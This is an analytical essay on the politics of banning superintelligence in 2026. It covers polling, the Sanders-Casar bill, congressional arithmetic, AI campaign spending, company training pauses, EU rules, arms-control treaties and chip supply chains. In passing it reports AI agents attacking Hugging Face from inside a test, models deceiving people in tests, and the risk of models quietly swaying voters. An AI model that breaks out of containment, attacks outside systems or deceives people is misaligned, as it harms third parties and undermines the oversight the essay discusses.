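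The two polls asked different questions nine years apart, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from the birth. Some people had probably already come to accept IVF during the 1970s, and some may have thought it sinful without wanting to ban it. Still, the birth of a healthy baby was stronger evidence against the most frightening objection than any argument could have been.

The first superintelligence could not settle the debate the way the first IVF birth did. If the first IVF pregnancy had ended badly, it would have been a tragedy for one family, and doctors could have stopped. If supporters of a ban are right, nobody might be able to stop after a first failure with superintelligence. A success would reassure people, but it would come too late to help them decide whether to allow the attempt. Careful tests beforehand would help only if they were contained, but OpenAI's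 agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

A series of weaker AI systems could reassure people about superintelligence as the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, reassured them about IVF. Each model that produces a cure and harms nobody will make the next look safer, and people may reasonably relax a little each time. But the safety of a system too weak to escape control is weak evidence that a system strong enough to escape would be safe. Majority support for a ban could therefore fade for reasons that would have been sound about IVF but are much weaker about superintelligence.

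### Why weakly held opinions move

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people answer poll questions from whichever considerations come to mind, rather than from finished opinions. A simple version of his model shows why some majorities are fragile. Suppose a person has heard three arguments about a ban, two for and one against, and answers according to one of them at random. The chance of a pro-ban answer is 67%. After the person hears two more arguments against, the chance falls to 40%. Someone who has already heard 20 arguments for and 10 against also starts at 67%, but the same two additions lower the chance only to 62.5%.

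Most people are probably nearer the first case, because few have given superintelligence much thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports an early summer poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction, compared with one in 18 of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. People who truly believed AI was likely to kill them would presumably rank it higher, so many who called extinction likely may have agreed with the idea without really believing it.

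The Annenberg panel is less discouraging. The correlation between people's expectations of AI in the spring and in the summer was 0.64, where 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none. Many individuals therefore changed their answers while the total stayed the same. But the correlation for how often they used AI, which is a habit rather than an opinion, was only 0.66. Views of AI are therefore about as stable as the habit of using it, which suggests that people's views can change but aren't random.

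Opposition could also come to matter more to voters without becoming more common. If the 27% who expect extinction began to vote on the issue, polls of support for a ban might barely change, but legislators would notice. The midterm exit poll may be an early sign of this, although its question combined AI and data centres.

### Persuasion by AI

AI itself may soon influence public opinion on a ban. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

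The donations make the result harder to dismiss. Participants can claim to have changed their minds out of politeness, but few would give away money for that reason. Still, persuading someone to donate is different from turning them against a policy they support, and being three times as effective as a canvasser means less if canvassers persuade very few people. An experiment also guarantees that participants hear the AI out, which a campaign can't.

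For now, few voters would give an AI the chance to talk them out of supporting a ban. Pointer reports that about 21% of Americans had used AI, or planned to, for information about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterms, and 12% for information about how to vote. Suppose that 60% of voters support a ban, that 21% of these supporters ask an AI about it, and that the AI changes the minds of one in five who ask. Support would fall by about 2.5 points (60 × 0.21 × 0.2). A 60% majority would survive that, but the loss would be more than enough to decide a close vote. California's Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically engineered food, would have passed if 1.5% of voters had switched from no to yes.

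Supporters of a ban could use the same systems, and nothing in the experiment suggests that AI can argue only one side. But the companies that a ban would stop also decide how their models answer questions about it. A company could sway people without telling its model to campaign, if the model gave the medical benefits first and the risks briefly, in millions of private conversations that no opponent could hear and answer. Getting caught would hurt the companies, since the Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 74% of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

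## How a majority becomes national law, and who organises for and against

A legislator voting on a ban has more reason to care how many voters would change their own vote over it than how many support it. Suppose that 68% of voters in a district support a ban and 25% oppose it, the shares that Data for Progress found nationally for the Sanders-Casar bill. If 2% of the supporters would abandon a legislator who voted against the ban, and 8% of the opponents would abandon one who voted for it, the legislator would lose 1.4% of the electorate by voting against it and 2% by voting for it, so voting against it is safer even though most voters support it. Nobody has measured these rates, but a low rate for supporters is plausible, because only 6% of registered voters in the poll that Jain reported named AI as one of their two most important issues.

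Organised interests make the imbalance worse. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain little from their own effort. If half of America's roughly 270 million adults gave a dollar to a campaign for a ban, they would raise $135 million, but no single dollar would change the result, so few people would bother. A company worth $1 trillion that spent $125 million on politics would recover the money if the spending prevented a 0.0125% fall in its value.

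Olson's argument fits superintelligence imperfectly. Someone who really believed that AI would kill their children would have more at stake than any shareholder, and the companies don't all want the same laws. But opponents of a ban have another advantage in the United States, because they only need to stop a bill at one stage. It has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block it, and the president can veto it.

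### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

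The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later summary, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

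The first version might have outlawed a product already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could count as artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person. The later version is less likely to have that effect, but it would still ban much less capable systems than the Statement on Superintelligence would. For example, a system slightly better than people in 60% of fields would arguably be illegal under the bill but legal under the Statement. Neither summary specifies whether "human" means a typical person or the best expert.

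A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Regulators would have to establish that a system had this ability before it was used, so the bill includes a list of warning signs to help them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Existing models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator might apply the ban to systems far below superintelligence. Many of the voters who told Data for Progress that they supported the bill probably weren't thinking of a ban that broad.

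The pause has a clearer boundary. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Ten thousand of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could do that much in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, so the pause would cover most leading models since 2023.

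During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Even a company that found a dangerous fault in its model would need an exception to retrain it. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. A president could therefore shorten it by filling the posts quickly, and senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's head. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies had joined by the following March. But those agencies already existed, whereas the AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies subject to the pause.

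After the pause, mandatory standards would require developers to submit plans before building an advanced system and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. The ban on superintelligence would remain.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which means dissolving the company and cancelling its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Personal penalties may deter more than corporate ones, because investors whose company is dissolved can found another, while a convicted researcher has to serve the sentence.

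The bill also makes a worldwide ban a goal of American foreign policy, but the domestic ban would not depend on other countries acting first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban and wants "a more measured approach". He has also called for an enforceable deal with China, so people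 who want the race to end disagree about this bill.

### The votes in the next Congress

Both bills were still in committee after the midterm elections, and both lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original co-sponsor, wants the ban, the pause and tighter regulation to top the Democrats' agenda "on day 1".

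The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. If every member votes, the bill would face these hurdles:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | +41 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | −31 |
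| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | −11 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat would vote for a ban, which is far from certain. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes several AI bills and drafts but no consensus on which ideas should become law.

Donald Trump would likely veto a ban on superintelligence. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using the word for AI in general, so he may have no considered view on systems that exceed humans at everything. But his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and the Sanders-Casar bill depends on that kind of approval. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress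 Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to write light-touch rules. Geoffrey Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act, and Trump's term ends well after that, in January 2029.

Enough Republicans sometimes join the Democrats on AI to reach the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from some of the costs of supplying data centres with power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But senators who worry about electricity bills don't necessarily want to ban superintelligence.

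Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him. The Republican speaker of the House and his Democratic counterpart both want the defence bill to restrict sales of AI chips to China. A ban on superintelligence would need the same backing from both parties' leaders to pass this way, and it doesn't have that now.

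Mandatory standards are closer to passing than a ban. Lawmakers have proposed safety standards, independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch". Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. These proposals resemble the standards voters preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

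It is hard to predict whether standards would make a ban easier to pass. Voters who think the government has dealt with AI may lose interest in a ban. But a ban needs inspectors, reporting duties and a legal definition of dangerous systems, and a law on standards could establish all of these. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago, partly because several states have begun passing laws aggressively.

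Supporters of a ban can seek state laws instead of a federal one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where citizens can put a law on the ballot without the legislature's consent. But companies could respond to a state ban by moving their training elsewhere, and Congress could override the ban. Congress has not agreed on whether federal AI rules should replace state ones, so the dispute over a ban is partly about whether states or the federal government should decide.

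### Who wants a ban and who wants a slower pace

The campaign for restraint looks larger than the campaign for a ban because several groups in it want much less.

Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, eight days before he introduced his bill. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to go further in the short run than banning superintelligence. In December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He expects resistance to regulation to "break dramatically" once politicians see that their position is untenable. The nuclear freeze gives some reason to doubt this, since its supporters won most of their referendums but still lost in the Senate.

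ControlAI wants superintelligence banned, but its best-known success with legislators is winning support for binding regulation, which can stop well short of a ban. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined its call for such regulation of the most powerful AI systems. That is about 7% of the members of the two houses.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a slower pace. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for independent evaluators to work inside the companies, for developers to coordinate how fast they advance, and for countries to cooperate. A company can bring in evaluators alone, and Anthropic promised to, but the other two proposals require competitors and foreign governments to take part. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* ask only for the means to slow down.

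| Person or group | Policy |
|---|---|
| Sanders, Casar and Ansari | Permanent ban, with a pause until safety rules exist |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence |
| Irreplaceable | Halt to all frontier AI development |
| Amodei | Slower development, coordinated between companies and countries |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | The ability to slow development deliberately |
| Trump | Development at full speed, with voluntary safeguards |

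These people could work together on a law that slowed development next year. They would disagree once developers had good safeguards, because Amodei would presumably continue and Sanders would still forbid superintelligence. The companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown to a ban. Slower development costs them less and may protect the leaders from challengers, while a ban permanently limits what they can sell.

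Trump answered the calls for restraint with the White House Accord, which he signed on 29 September with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It commits the companies mainly to voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The Accord leaves room for later regulation, but companies could build a superintelligence without breaking it, and any that did break it would risk their reputation rather than their licence.

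The administration is also setting up a body to lead its AI policy. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions Trump's plans in September for an "AI Force" and an AI czar. By 4 October the AI Force had become the Super Intelligence Force, and Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to run it, Gizmodo reported. Choosing an intelligence chief fits Trump's view of AI as a race between nations. Trump has not given the force the job of pursuing a ban, though a later president who wanted one might find it useful.

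### Campaign money

The two largest AI funding networks in the midterms both got much of their money from people who build or finance AI. Leading the Future, which wants a single federal framework instead of separate state laws, had $125 million from donors including Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, part of a rival network that supports more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. (This Public First is not the London research firm that polled for Politico.)

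*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (hrnews1, 2026) notes that the $125 million is Leading the Future's own total for its network, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Some of this money is hard to trace because the network includes a nonprofit that can pay for advertisements without disclosing its donors.

The side that wanted stricter rules appears to have spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending above $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. This is unusual in a dispute over regulating an industry, and Olson's theory would not have predicted it without a rich company on the side of regulation. But Public First campaigns for regulation rather than a ban. Anthropic could spend against a serious attempt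 to ban superintelligence, and the industry could unite against it, as the food companies did against California's labels.

Both sides were wary of advertising what they wanted. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early Leading the Future advertisement for a Texas Republican that praised "American technology investment" and the race with China but never mentioned AI directly. The Intercept analysed federal filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Primaries have few voters, so money goes further there. The industry's strategists probably also saw how unpopular data centres had become and decided to keep out of sight.

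Leading the Future's clearest victory was the primary defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It contributed $8 million towards his defeat, while Public First spent $15 million to help him. The race was an odd warning to other legislators, because the side with nearly twice as much money lost.

Of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These records are hard to compare because Leading the Future spread its money among many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Supporting them may buy access after the election, but their victories don't show that voters approved of the network's policy.

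These sums are modest compared with other political spending. The crypto industry's fund spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million. Musk has called for more government oversight of AI, yet he spent over $200 million in Texas alone supporting candidates from the party that has resisted it. Donors' statements about AI may therefore not predict how they spend their money.

### What the midterms showed

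In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and two thirds said that AI will do society more harm than good. The first figure isn't directly comparable with Jain's 6%, because Jain's respondents could name only two issues, while a voter in the exit poll could call AI, prices, health care and the war in Iran all major factors. AI evidently bothered most voters, but it may not have been the issue that decided their votes.

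Other explanations for the Democrats' victory are at least as good. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) adds that candidates who did campaign on AI talked about lost jobs, utility bills and children's safety. A politician can respond to all of those concerns without banning superintelligence.

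Individual races support the same reading. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centres to help unseat Republicans. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had written sweeping state AI laws, won seats in the House. In South Carolina, committees tied to the AI industry spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The closest a pause came to a victory was in Michigan, where William Lawrence won a House seat after opposing local data centres and calling for a pause on AI development. His campaign centred on the data centres, so the result doesn't show whether voters supported a pause or only his opposition to the data centres.

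Data centres were also on the ballot directly. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, counts more than 40 local measures restricting them that passed. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, relays a lower count of about 33 restrictive measures passed, which is still about three quarters of the roughly 45 data-centre measures on the ballot. According to Landes, voters were mainly concerned about bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. They could vote directly on harms they could see, whereas they currently have no direct vote on banning superintelligence and no comparable harms from it in view.

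The election may still change how legislators judge the political risk of regulating AI. Before November, a member of Congress could conclude from Bores's experience that regulating AI invites a well-funded opponent, but now the same member can conclude from Graham's that the industry's support is a liability. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* notes that Brockman had already backed out of a further $25 million donation in September. But Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, so it isn't settled which conclusion legislators will draw.

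### How the European Union compares

The European Union has already done part of what Sanders and Casar propose. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation. It also places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the American bill. They can keep developing such models, but they must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

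The European Union's institutions differ from Congress in ways that would both help and hinder a ban. No president can veto a European law, and no single government can block one of this kind. The Council, which represents the governments, needs the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models. They had about 47% of the population, more than the 35% needed to block the law, but a blocking minority must also include a fourth state. They settled for a compromise, and the Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, almost three years after the European Commission proposed it.

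Only the European Commission can formally propose an EU law banning superintelligence, so a majority in the European Parliament can't begin the process by itself. Citizens can ask the Commission for a proposal by collecting a million signatures from at least seven EU countries, but the Commission may decline.

A European ban would also reach fewer of the relevant companies than an American one. It could forbid anyone to develop a superintelligence in Europe and keep one off a market of about 450 million people, but it couldn't stop a company from training one in Texas. A ban faces more obstacles in Congress, but Congress has authority over most of the companies closest to building superintelligence.

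### What the companies' own pauses prove

In 2026 several companies paused parts of their own AI development, although some opponents of a ban argue that nobody can stop it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This training prepares its newest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to Press Trust of India, OpenAI also paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them tools. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

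Stopping is technically easy, at least for the company that owns the computers. Managers could order a halt within days, and a pause of a few weeks did not ruin the business. The company could also physically comply if a government ordered the same halt.

But each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it ended the hold on its largest run, so the August pause didn't keep its flagship off the market for long. A ten-year ban would last about 260 times as long as the two-week pause, and investors who tolerate a short delay might not keep funding a company whose most ambitious product had become illegal. The pauses also followed particular failures that engineers could try to fix, whereas supporters of a ban want companies to stop before a failure, even when engineers believe everything is under control.

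The companies had promised to halt if their systems became unsafe, but Sanders' office said on 3 September that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". That was harsh so soon after OpenAI's August pause, and OpenAI's later decisions make it look harsher. OpenAI said, though, that it would resume the training it stopped in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the decision stays with the company. External auditors under the White House Accord might disagree, but they couldn't order it to keep waiting.

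## What happens when most states want a ban and the leading states do not

A national ban stops at the border, so governments that want superintelligence banned everywhere need a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. If 190 countries banned superintelligence and the United States, China and Britain stayed out, the United States could let its companies build it without violating the treaty. A rule that nearly all states follow as a legal duty can eventually bind states that never agreed to it, but a state that has objected from the start can usually claim an exemption.

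A vote in the United Nations General Assembly would not bind the leading states, because its resolutions are only recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but it did not require any state to give up weapons.

The Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. It therefore could not impose a ban on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, unless both accepted it. If they did, they could try to use the Council to extend the ban to countries that never signed. The Council did something similar in 2004, when it ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

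### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A week of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 showed how little a large majority of states can do in a forum where every state has a veto. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties can each block a decision (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

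Nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia, Israel and other arms producers objected, according to Mother Jones. If all the supporters were parties to the convention, they made up about 78% of its 128 parties. In most parliaments, that share would be enough to change the constitution. But unanimity among so many states is unlikely even without determined opponents. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28%.

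Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. That instrument may be voluntary. Even if the drafters make it binding, a later meeting would have to adopt it by consensus, so Russia could object then.

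Russia wasn't the only obstacle. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet it also lists European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting or open to a new protocol. Any count of supporters is uncertain, because a government can be open to a protocol and still want it to be voluntary, and because governments could sound more willing than they were as long as Russia was certain to refuse.

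The talks are in their fourteenth year. If the experts who expect superintelligence within ten years are right, a treaty that took this long would arrive after it.

Autonomous weapons are in one respect harder to ban than superintelligence, because armies already use similar systems. Mother Jones notes that many drones in the war in Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target. The same forum did agree in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before they were in regular use, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But armies gave up little, because they could keep their lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

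### A treaty outside the forum

After the talks, the physicist Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere", in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). A group of states did this in 2008, negotiating its own ban on cluster munitions after failing to get one in Geneva. More than 100 countries have joined.

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the ban still had some effect on them. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The effect didn't last through a major war. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

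Such a treaty can also lose members when an outsider threatens them. In 2025, five countries that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave a similar ban on anti-personnel mines that Russia had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the Geneva forum would do least for the countries most afraid of Russia, though it could set clear rules for its members and stigmatize the weapons, and its supporters could probably finish it sooner. A superintelligence treaty without the United States or China would have the same weakness if a member came to think it needed its own superintelligence for protection.

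### What people in nine countries accept

The public is more evenly split than the governments in Geneva were. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 internet users in China, the United States, Taiwan and six European countries early that year. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

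In every country the least popular use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. It was 4.15 in Germany, 4.42 in France and 4.65 in Italy. Americans and Chinese were also neutral or mildly accepting on average. Respondents in China and Taiwan were more favourable to military AI in general and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses than Europeans did.

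Respondents agreed much more strongly with the broad principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Britons averaged 6.13 out of 7 and Germans 6.17. Many of them probably endorsed the principle and then tolerated a machine that violates it, perhaps because it was defensive and attacked only "enemy units". People who support a ban on superintelligence could likewise tolerate building it if their governments described it as a defense against a rival's superintelligence.

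Other things being equal, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.1 points for each point on the risk scale. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may expect other countries to develop military AI and conclude that their own must do the same. But they can't rule out that people who think AI is powerful simply expect more from it, both good and bad. If the first explanation is right, a campaign that persuades people that superintelligence is dangerous could also persuade some of them that their country should build it first.

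The survey didn't ask about a treaty, and people who accept an autonomous weapon might still prefer that neither side had one. But the American and Chinese governments can resist binding rules on these weapons without clearly defying their own publics.

### The nuclear ban that no nuclear power joined

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest example of a majority of states banning something that the states that have it intend to keep. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to open negotiations in which no state would have a veto. The following July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

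The vote looks nearly unanimous because about 70 states, including all nine with nuclear weapons, didn't take part. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they never intended to join. By the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. The nine nuclear-armed states have about 45% of the world's people, so the majority was much larger when counted by states than by population.

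The treaty has had some influence on investors. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The treaty hasn't visibly influenced the size of nuclear arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 270 warheads when states adopted the treaty and about 600 at the start of 2025.

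### Why the chemical weapons ban was different

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

Diplomats wrote this treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, like the Geneva forum on autonomous weapons. A consensus rule is a serious obstacle only when a state with enough at stake is willing to use its veto, so the rule itself was not what defeated the majority in November 2026.

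The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on chemical weapons before most countries had the chance to vote for one. In June 1990 George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop producing the weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Both countries lost fairly little by giving them up. Soldiers with masks and suits can fight through a gas attack, the wind can carry the gas back to the side that released it, and both countries still had nuclear weapons to deter an enemy. The old stocks were also leaking and expensive to guard.

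The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. It did so by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect. States that ignore the treaty banning nuclear weapons don't lose any trade.

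Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention hasn't guaranteed compliance. International investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. But no member now admits to having a stock of chemical weapons, while nine countries still have nuclear weapons.

Whether superintelligence looks more like nuclear weapons or poison gas depends on what leaders believe about it. If they expect to control it, it looks more valuable than nuclear weapons, and they have a strong reason to stay out of a ban. Leaders who expect to lose control of it will see something closer to gas, which can blow back on the side that releases it. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so a ban would not require any government to destroy one, but leaders can be just as reluctant to give up something they expect to have.

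A capable state may also hold back without being legally bound. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Yet from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear explosive. Restraint was easier for the United States because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could expect a halt to preserve its lead, whereas a ban on superintelligence would let its rivals catch up.

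### What the other states could withhold

The United States and China have nearly all the leading AI companies. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15% in China. But neither country makes everything its developers need:

| Needed for frontier AI | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Chip designs | United States (Nvidia, Google, AMD), China (Huawei) |
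| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC), with some production in the United States and South Korea |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML), with German optics |
| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |
| Chemicals for making chips | Japan |

In theory, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips without help from either of the leading states. No coalition has more direct leverage over superintelligence, and these four wouldn't need a majority of states behind them to use it.

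Cutting off chip supplies would be very hard to organize. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and chips are among their most valuable exports. ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts, which the United States could withhold in retaliation. Developers would also keep the chips they already have. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years after the last delivery, developers could do work with their existing chips that would have required about 23 times as many when deliveries stopped. A cut-off would therefore probably slow the approach to superintelligence, perhaps by years, but not prevent it.

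The big powers can also use supply chains against the coalition. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in those countries, but the United States could use the same licences to punish a government that joined a ban. Brazil was one of the seven countries that had proposed treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. China could also use export controls, as it has a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended this ban, but only until later in November.

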